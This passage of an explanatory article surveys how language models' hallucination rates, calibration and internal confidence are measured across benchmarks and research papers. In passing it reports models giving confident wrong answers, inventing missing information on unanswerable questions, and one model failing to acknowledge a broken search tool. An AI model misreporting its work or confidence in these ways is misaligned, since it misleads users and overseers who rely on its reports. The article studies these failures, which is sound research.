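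Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% within a month, although its accuracy hardly changed. Correcting faulty questions might explain this, because a model that rarely guesses makes few real mistakes, and wrong answer keys could account for most of its apparent ones. But faulty questions should have added errors to GPT-6 Astra's total too, and its rate only fell from 51% to 50%. Harder new questions may have offset the correction for Astra. Until someone explains Argon's drop, the gap between 4% and 11% deserves less trust than the gap between 11% and 50%.

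### Whether a low rate costs correct answers

A model could get a low hallucination rate by withholding answers it knows. Argon's first results suggested this might be happening, since its accuracy was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model, and 13 points below GPT-6 Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon later got 10 more questions right per 100 than Argon and only two or three more wrong. So a developer can improve accuracy from one model to the next while keeping the hallucination rate low. Carbon might still get more questions right if it guessed instead of declining.

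The direct test would be to run one model twice on the same questions, once allowing it to decline and once making it answer everything. Artificial Analysis doesn't do this, but Argon's results limit how many right answers it could have lost by declining. On the revised questions it got 48% right and 2% wrong, and left the other half unanswered or only partly answered. If it would have gotten half of those right by guessing, which is a generous assumption for questions it skipped, it would have ended up with 73% right and 27% wrong. Declining would then have removed 93% of its errors and 34% of its right answers. If it would have gotten fewer of the skipped questions right, it lost an even smaller share of its right answers. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, removing 80% of errors from a similar starting point also removed 52% of the right answers. Argon's confidence evidently separates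 right answers from wrong ones better than the simulated scores did, at least on questions of this kind, where a model may either have learned an obscure fact or have nothing to go on.

The trade-off hasn't gone away, however. Opus 5.5 attempted about 20 more questions per 100 than Carbon, and ended up with roughly 7 more right answers and 12 or 13 more wrong ones. The models don't know the same things, so this isn't a clean measure of what guessing adds. It does show what a user would be choosing between. Whether 7 more right answers are worth 12 more errors depends on what an error costs, and the index's answer of one point is only one possibility. Applying other penalties to the same results changes the order:

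| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 79 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 (the benchmark's index) | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −29 | −91 | 17 | 29 |

Argon ranks last when wrong answers carry no penalty and first when each one loses 9 points. These scores are approximate, and they would be unfair as a ranking of what the models could do, because nobody told the models about the penalties of 3 or 9 points, and they might have declined more often if told. But the scores describe fairly well what a user gets from a model that applies the same caution to everything.

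Fable 5.2 makes about 12 errors per 100 questions, compared with 17 for Opus 5.5, even though its hallucination rate is slightly higher. It answers more questions correctly, so it has fewer left to guess at. But of the 21 questions per 100 that it doesn't get right, it still gives a wrong answer to more than half instead of declining.

Some of the lowest rates belong to models with very little knowledge. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, ranked first on an earlier version of the leaderboard with a rate of 1%. In OpenAI's September 2025 post about their research, Kalai and colleagues explain that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to work out how likely its answer is to be right. A low rate is therefore impressive only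 alongside high accuracy.

Effort also affects the rate. Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Extra reasoning may lead the model to a plausible answer where it would otherwise have declined, although this single comparison can't establish the cause. Carbon's hallucination rate is therefore incomplete without the effort setting.

### SimpleQA and its corrected version

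OpenAI's September 2025 post also gives an earlier version of the SimpleQA comparison between two of its models, with slightly different figures. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. By Artificial Analysis' definitions, o4-mini has a hallucination rate of 99% and an index of −51, while GPT-5-thinking-mini has a rate of 33% and an index of −4.

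That trade-off is better than the one for Opus 5.5 and Carbon because both OpenAI models could answer so few SimpleQA questions correctly. When a model is right on only a quarter of the questions, most of its guesses are very unlikely to be right, so it gives up few correct answers by declining instead. As models learn more, the questions they might usefully decline include more that they would have answered correctly.

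Google researchers found wrong answer keys, near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics in SimpleQA, and in 2025 they released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned subset of 1,000 questions. Such corrections matter more as models improve. If 3% of a test's answer keys are wrong, they barely affect the result of a model marked wrong on 75% of questions, but they might account for more than half the errors of a model marked wrong on 5%.

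SimpleQA Verified ranks models by an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. With c right answers and m attempts out of N questions, this works out to

F = 2c / (N + m)

One more attempt, with a probability q of being right, adds an average of 2q to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator, so it raises the score only if q > F/2. For GPT-5-thinking-mini on the original SimpleQA, F would be 0.30, and any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right would raise the score. An F-score therefore discourages only guesses that are very unlikely to be right, and a model trained to maximize it would guess far more than one trained to maximize AA-Omniscience's index.

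### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues, who found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, asked models how sure they were, which none of these benchmarks does. They preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses in advance so that they couldn't choose among results afterwards. Five of their 11 models were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were ordinary chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice questions, each model had to give every option a probability, and the researchers took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer.

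The average combines very different results from different tests. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. They were also overconfident when judging whether supplied answers were true, in a set where about half of the answers were deliberate fabrications. All but the smallest Llama were underconfident on science questions and reading passages, which were easy for them. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

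Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone, since tasks such as logic problems and reading passages also differ in other ways. It uses the task described earlier, guessing a person's age at death, which gets easier as the allowed margin of error widens from 1 year to 5, 10 and then 20. Official US life tables give the true probability that any guess is correct, so the difficulty of each question is known before any model answers it. Some studies instead call a question hard because models got it wrong. Some of those errors are bad luck, so the models' confidence on those questions will look too high even if it was reasonable.

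The models still showed the hard-easy effect. As the figures given earlier show, they were far too confident when their answers had to be within one year and too cautious when they only had to be within 20 years. The researchers measured the effect by how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. If a model states the same confidence for every question, its overconfidence rises exactly as fast as its accuracy falls, and the slope is close to 1. The slope is 0 if its confidence follows the true probability. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

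Michael and colleagues favor the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A model that always states 80% confidence but gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right would be underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 30 on the hard ones, even with no general bias towards overconfidence. A model whose confidence varies with difficulty, but not enough, will show a weaker form of the same pattern.

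The most useful comparison is between the two types of model, because they were almost equally good at the task:

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the guess was close enough | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

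The best possible guesses would have been close enough 56.8% of the time, so neither group had much room to improve its accuracy. The reasoning models were better at estimating how likely they were to be right, which suggests that self-knowledge can vary a lot between models of nearly equal accuracy. But the two groups also differ in size, age and training, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

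Guessing an age at death is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The chance of success also depends on the number of years allowed, which the question states. When asked for an obscure date or name, a model has to detect that it lacks the information, which may be much harder. The researchers also discarded 54 replies that hedged with words such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them, and kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form. This cut the logic problems from 230 to 86. These exclusions could have removed some of the cases in which models were least sure.

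The hard-easy effect is also a reason for caution about AA-Omniscience, which selects questions that leading models find difficult. Overconfidence should be greatest on such questions, so a model that guesses too readily there could be well calibrated, or even underconfident, on the easier questions that people ask every day.

### Long answers and ordinary use

Short questions make a model choose between answering and declining, which it rarely has to do in conversation. The AA-Omniscience prompt requires the answer with no explanation, so a model has little room to give an answer and mark it as doubtful. If the model hedges anyway, the grader can count the hedge as a refusal. In one of the examples given to the grader, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the right answer is Carl Ginet. A reply that the model doesn't know, but that it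 could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as not attempted. It scores zero, the same as "I don't know", although it would help someone who was willing to check two names.

A single label of right, wrong or declined doesn't fit a long answer in which the model responds to the question but leaves out a doubtful detail, or states nineteen facts correctly and invents the twentieth. Even if each of 20 facts has an independent 98% chance of being right, about one answer in three contains at least one error. Researchers have to break the answer into separate claims and check each one to find out whether the model hedges the doubtful facts and not the solid ones.

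The questions and settings also differ from everyday use. AA-Omniscience is in English, draws heavily on American and British sources, and switches off web search, which many chatbots now have. Its instructions encourage models to decline, which ordinary users seldom do in their prompts. Most of the autumn results for Anthropic and OpenAI models come from runs at maximum effort. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 costs about ten times as much per task at that setting as at low effort. Google had released both Gemini 4 models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis first tested them, so most people couldn't yet use the leading models with the lowest rates.

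## Laboratory measurements: what models can tell about their own errors

A benchmark records whether a model answered or declined, but not how confident it was. Researchers have to measure a model's internal confidence to find out whether anything inside it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. By most measures, models are more confident when they are right. But internal confidence is far from a perfect guide to which answers are right, and the confidence a model states often doesn't reflect the difference.

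### Four ways to measure internal confidence

The simplest measure, token probability, works best on multiple-choice questions, where the researcher only has to compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. In free-form answers, the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, so "Washington" and "George Washington" can each get a low probability even if the model strongly favors Washington.

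Another approach is to ask the model about its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer a question, then showed them the question and answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability a model assigned to "A" P(True). It was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for computer code and math problems than for short answers.

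A researcher can also sample several answers and see whether they agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers per question and used a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

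semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

This is the simpler of their two versions. The other also uses token probabilities, but performs about the same.

In one of their examples, a model was asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose seven of ten replies mean G12C and three mean G12D. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. If the ten replies were all worded differently, an entropy calculated from the wording would also be 2.30, even though they gave only two different answers.

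The score of 0.61 measures how much the replies to the question vary, so it is the same whether the user sees G12C or G12D. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call this kind of spread "uncertainty" and use "confidence" for the chance that a particular answer is right. Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors, since ten replies of G12D would score 0. The method can also group replies wrongly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one reply and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

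The remaining method is a probe, a small statistical model that predicts correctness from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researcher runs the language model on many questions with known answers, records the activations at the end of each question, and finds the weighted sum of them that best predicts which questions the model gets right. The probe can then estimate how likely the model is to get a new question right before it starts answering. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added an extra output to the model, and trained the model to predict the share of answers that were right.

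Farquhar and colleagues compared all four approaches on 30 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC, at 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both a token-probability measure and a simple probe. However, semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers to every question.

### How post-training damages calibration

Kadavath and colleagues found that the token probabilities of large pretrained models matched their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and that this match, called calibration, generally improved with model size. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports similarly good calibration for the pretrained GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

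Post-training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and introduces a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effects of these two changes in six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models have 4 to 70 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table shows MMLU results averaged across the six models, with confidence read from the probabilities of the four answer letters.

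| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Accuracy rose by almost 5 points, but calibration error (ECE) more than tripled, and most of that increase came from the training rather than the format. The increase varied widely between models. ECE roughly doubled in the larger Llama, from 0.057 to 0.109, and rose almost sevenfold in the smaller Gemma, from 0.062 to 0.421. Developers' post-training choices may therefore affect calibration a great deal.

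The two kinds of training reward different things, which helps explain the damage. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model can't tell which case it is facing. Let q be the probability it gives to A. Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so the average penalty is

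−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, the true frequency. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer produces an average reward of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, so the training pushes a justified confidence of 70% towards 100%. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which keeps the confidence from reaching 100%.

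*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, and its results fit this explanation. The versions are the pretrained model, the same model after further training on example answers, and that second version after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. The first two versions, which were trained with the same kind of penalty, were fairly well calibrated, but the third was significantly miscalibrated.

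Some of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the "temperature" of their post-trained models by dividing the logarithms of the option probabilities by a constant, converting the results back to probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. At their chosen temperature of 2.5, a model that gave 99% to one of two options would give it 86%. This single setting largely fixed calibration on three tests. With two options, the adjustment lowers every confidence above 50% but keeps the answers in the same order, so its success suggests that post-training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence rather than erased the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature setting couldn't fix.

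### Bias towards the model's own answers

One problem with stated confidence is that it depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options of each MMLU question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They then asked the model how confident it was that the option was right.

On average, the models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was not. The difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 points for percentages, and 27 points when the models chose a phrase from a scale between "very low" and "very high". On that scale, the difference was 46 points for one Qwen3 model but only 2.5 for the larger Llama. The bias also appeared on math problems and open-ended questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

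This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it had grounds for giving it. This inference would often be sensible, because a model's own answers are right more often than options picked at random. In this experiment, however, the researchers inserted the answers, and three out of four were wrong. The experiment shows that a model's confidence in an answer changes with whom the answer is attributed to, but the size of the effect may differ for answers the model chose itself.

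The proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. Anyone can try this by pasting an answer into a new chat. In the experiment, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.26 for confidence expressed in phrases, and average confidence fell by almost the same amount, 0.27. Because most of the options were wrong and the models were overconfident, lowering every rating would have had much the same effect, so the lower ECE doesn't show that the models got better at spotting errors. There is some sign that they did, since many wrong options were rated near zero as the user's answer but up to 60% as the model's own. But the models remained overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so their ratings should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 135% and 243% for the user's answers, depending on the method, and between 198% and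 315% for the model's own.

Kim and Kang didn't tell the model whose answer it was rating, and found a smaller bias. On questions they had gotten wrong, models gave their own answers 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers. A model may find its own mistakes plausible, whoever seems to have made them. More worryingly, stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs the right answer got lower confidence. The spelling of a right answer had a bigger effect. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of the answer with the standard one raised confidence by 11.4 points.

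### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

If a model holds information about its accuracy but states a confidence that doesn't match, the link between the two may be at fault. Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for this in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the accuracy probe for the Qwen model explained 55% of the variation, and the confidence probe 85%.

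A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activation space, so researchers can compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

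The angle between two probes is weak evidence on its own that they measure different things. A model of this size has thousands of activations per layer, and in a space with that many dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give similar readings if the activations they rely on rise and fall together.

Their intervention is more convincing. By adding or subtracting a multiple of a confidence direction during generation, they raised the Llama model's average stated confidence on math problems from 45% to 86%, or lowered it to 18%. They then used the accuracy probe to choose the adjustment for each question. ECE on math problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. A usable estimate of accuracy was therefore present before the model began its answer. But extracting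 it required a probe trained on solved math problems, which may mostly detect how hard a problem looks.

Miao and Ungar also report a worse result when a model is asked to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy in its activations were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to do both, the two directions were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. The request to solve the problem seems enough to cause the reversal, without any reasoning.

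Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a different mechanism, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch them off. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. A similar error can occur without this intervention if a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model doesn't know the fact it is asked for. This would explain some confident errors about moderately well-known people, although the researchers traced the mechanism in only a few examples.

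### How the way of measuring changes the result

Researchers have disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts accuracy. Kim and Kang's experiment, which kept each answer fixed and changed the text before it, suggests one reason. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, so the same answers could support either conclusion. In 8 of the 20 pairings of a model with a question set, changing the context clearly reversed which measure was better calibrated.

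Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's made little difference. Stated confidence led token probability by 13 points of AUROC before the move and 15 after. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess put token probability ahead by 2 points. The full original prompt, which also asked for a probability, increased that lead to between 5 and 6 points.

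If a system declines to answer when token probability is low, developers need to set the cutoff using the same prompt that the system will use. The average score is so much lower with a bare question that a cutoff of 0.5 might block most answers after a bare question but let most through after the original prompt.

A model's stated confidence can differ from how often it gives an answer when sampled, even when the prompt supplies the right probability. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models were told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models could repeat the figure, but they didn't generate "heads" and "tails" with matching probabilities. Samples can also agree because of a bias toward one answer instead of knowledge. Asked for a random number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60% of the time. This is a problem for faithful uncertainty, which treats such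 agreement as confidence.

### Whether better probes could find a signal of truth

Yona and colleagues disagree with researchers who believe models contain a better signal of truth than current methods extract. The more optimistic view draws on research by Gekhman and colleagues into "hidden knowledge", facts that a model holds internally but doesn't express in its answers. The success of semantic entropy also supports this view. Farquhar and colleagues take that success to mean that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work suggested, because a model's sampled answers can reveal uncertainty that it doesn't report when asked.

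A general signal of truth should work on new kinds of questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training P(IK) on trivia alone and then on four tasks together. The table gives AUROC for their largest model (52 billion parameters).

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
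| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems (not in either training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped the model predict its own errors on arithmetic, but its predictions on the passages were little better than chance. Broader training improved its predictions on word problems, which it had not trained on, so some of this ability transfers to new tasks. Calibration transferred less well. The trivia-trained model gave uniformly low confidence on the passages, and the broader training made an underconfident model overconfident on word problems. Farquhar and colleagues' simple probe also did worse on unfamiliar datasets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training on labeled answers.

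Even a probe that transfers may be detecting a question's difficulty instead of the model's knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility and trained two models of similar ability on different text. Each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This means much of what they had learned must concern which questions are hard for models in general. That helps separate a simple sum from an obscure date, but it helps less with two equally obscure dates when the model can give only one correctly.

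Yona and colleagues also point to errors that models make with high internal confidence, like the wrong answers that models repeated in the paired-answer experiment. They also cite an attempt to train models to confess, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for factual errors. They interpret this as a sign that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. Another possibility is that the models did represent their factual errors, but the training failed to use that signal.

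These results don't settle the dispute, because a failed probe doesn't prove there is nothing to find, and a successful one may have learned patterns specific to its dataset. A stricter test would use only questions that a model answers the same way every time, matched for difficulty, and would train the probe on some subjects and test it on others. If the probe could still separate right answers from wrong ones, the model would have to contain information about truth beyond its own consistency. An AUROC of 0.79 is high enough to warn a user, but the earlier simulation showed that it is too low to remove most errors without losing many right answers.

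### From small open models to leading ones

Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller or older than those people now use. Miao and Ungar tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Kim and Kang mainly tested models with 7 to 9 billion, with checks on models of up to 72 billion. Farquhar and colleagues used models from 2023. Such studies can show that a mechanism exists, but not that a leading model of 2026 shares it, and even less that the directions and error rates would be the same.

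The differences could make leading models' confidence more or less reliable than these results suggest. Kadavath and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both found that P(True) tends to improve with model size, so asking a leading model about its answer may work better. Leading models also reason at length before answering. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that this can break calibration, because a model may be unable to predict its answer before working through the problem. But the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested on LifeEval were much better calibrated than the chat models.

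Outside researchers can't run probes on closed models, so they have to ask questions and compare answers. Two examples are the test of GPT-5.2 for bias towards its own answers and the paired-answer check, which removed many errors from leading models of 2025. These tests show that such models have usable signs of doubt and report confidence in biased ways, but they don't show how the two are connected inside the model.

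Results from closed models aren't automatically stronger evidence, either. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four commercially available models for answers and confidence ratings, and concluded that the least competent models are the most overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 99.5%, though it got 80.9% of the questions right. But the main conclusion depends heavily on Kimi K2, which reportedly got 3.9% of trivia questions right, a score so low that faulty grading is the likelier explanation. The spread of Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence ratings is also suspect, with a reported mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 41. On a scale from 0 to 100, a mean of 86 allows a standard deviation of at most √(86 × 14), or about 35.

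## Experiments that raise accuracy, and what they do to confidence

A developer can make a model more accurate even if the model can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong. The main ways are to give the model more knowledge, reward factual answers in training, connect it to a search engine, or let it reason for longer before answering. But a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at recognizing the questions it still can't answer. In some experiments, training models to reason made them less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

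### More knowledge

A larger model has more parameters in which to store facts, and a larger training text repeats more facts often enough for the model to learn them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,104 questions that they had to answer from memory, such as the boiling point of triphosgene (206 °C). The questions reflect what many people want to know, and Wikipedia contains every answer, but the researchers kept only questions that each of five open models had failed.

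Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.2% of these questions right, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, got 76.4%. Wrong answers fell from about 35% to 22%, but Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer slightly less often, 1.4% of the time compared with 1.9%. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, was 94%, almost the same as the older model's 95%. These results fit Yona and colleagues' argument that most progress on factual questions has come from expanding models' knowledge, with little improvement in their awareness of its limits.

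A model that knows more can also give more wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the questions correctly and 31% incorrectly, while GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 16% incorrectly, and declined to answer two thirds. A user who switched from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 would get about 40 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The models may differ in training as well as size, so size may not explain all of the difference.

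Higher accuracy does not always mean greater knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. (A system card is the safety and performance document that a developer publishes with a model.) Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. More guessing could explain that result without any new knowledge. By contrast, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% of a set of hard questions right, while Mythos Preview got 60.1%. A gain that large is difficult to get by guessing obscure facts.

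### Training that rewards factual answers

To train a model for factuality, a developer can collect several of its answers to the same prompt, split them into separate claims and check each claim against a reference. Further training then makes the more accurate answers more likely. A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are right can improve its score by leaving out doubtful ones, so researchers also need to know how much correct information the answers still contain.

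OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both the errors and the correct claims in answers to real users' prompts, with web search available:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

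gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and only slightly fewer correct claims. But successive models differ in more than their factuality training, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from that training. Error rates also depend heavily on the prompts. No model, including o3, had a rate above 5.7% on the three public tests in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, but o3's rate on real traffic was more than twice that.

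Without search, GPT-5 improved on o3 mainly by declining to answer more often. Cheng and colleagues found that o3 got 57.0% of questions right and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%. Wrong answers fell from 41% to 31%, and right answers fell by about one per 100 questions.

Figures for newer models are harder to interpret. *Public evidence library* records that OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant than for GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, but users can't tell from a relative reduction how many errors remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged a mistake. The gains were largest when the models reasoned little or not at all.

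OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". These scores probably measure inaccurate statements about the model's own capabilities, not errors about the world, because the announcement describes a threefold drop in such statements, which matches the two scores. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

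### Search

A model with search writes a query, receives text from web pages, and can search again before answering. Cheng and colleagues gave all 15 models the same search engine and 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts to answer. For example, the models had to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*).

The best comparison of one model with and without search exaggerates the benefit of search. The test excluded every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search, so its score from memory was zero by construction. With search, it got 60.0% right, but a second attempt from memory would probably have gotten some of the questions right too. Before this filtering, earlier Gemini models gained less on one type of two-step question, getting 30% right without search and 38% with it. Search evidently helps much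 more when a model can find and combine the right pages.

The table compares the search questions with the earlier questions answered from memory. Wrong answers are all those that were neither right nor declined, so for the memory questions they include any replies the grader couldn't settle.

| Model | Right, from memory | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right, with search | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
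|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 94% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 70% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 80% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 64.3% | 93% | 60.0% | 18.5% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 20% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 30% |

All of the 15 models except GPT-5 mini had a lower hallucination rate with search. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that search made models more ready to decline. It plausibly could, because a failed search returns irrelevant pages, a sign of failure that the model may not have when it fails to remember an answer.

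Yona and colleagues object that a model with search may make few errors because its retrieval is good, even if its self-knowledge is poor, and that this weakness appears when a tool fails. OpenAI tested this with a task that needs a search tool that isn't working. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. The test left out the standard instructions that discourage such deception in OpenAI's products, so the gap may be smaller there. But Astra's improvement suggests that developers can reduce this kind of false confidence.

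### Longer reasoning and questions with no answer

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, rewarding answers that a program can check. If every training problem has an answer, the model may learn to produce one even when a question lacks the necessary information.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one, the question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, but the dog's weight isn't given. Others have a false premise or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made math and science problems unanswerable by deleting necessary information. They measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and counted replies that pointed out missing information or expressed uncertainty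 as abstentions.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared a version of Llama 3.3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the ordinary Llama model, and a reasoning model called s1.1 with the Qwen2.5 model it was built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on math and science problems, where such training usually improves accuracy. When a problem left out necessary information, the models often invented it.

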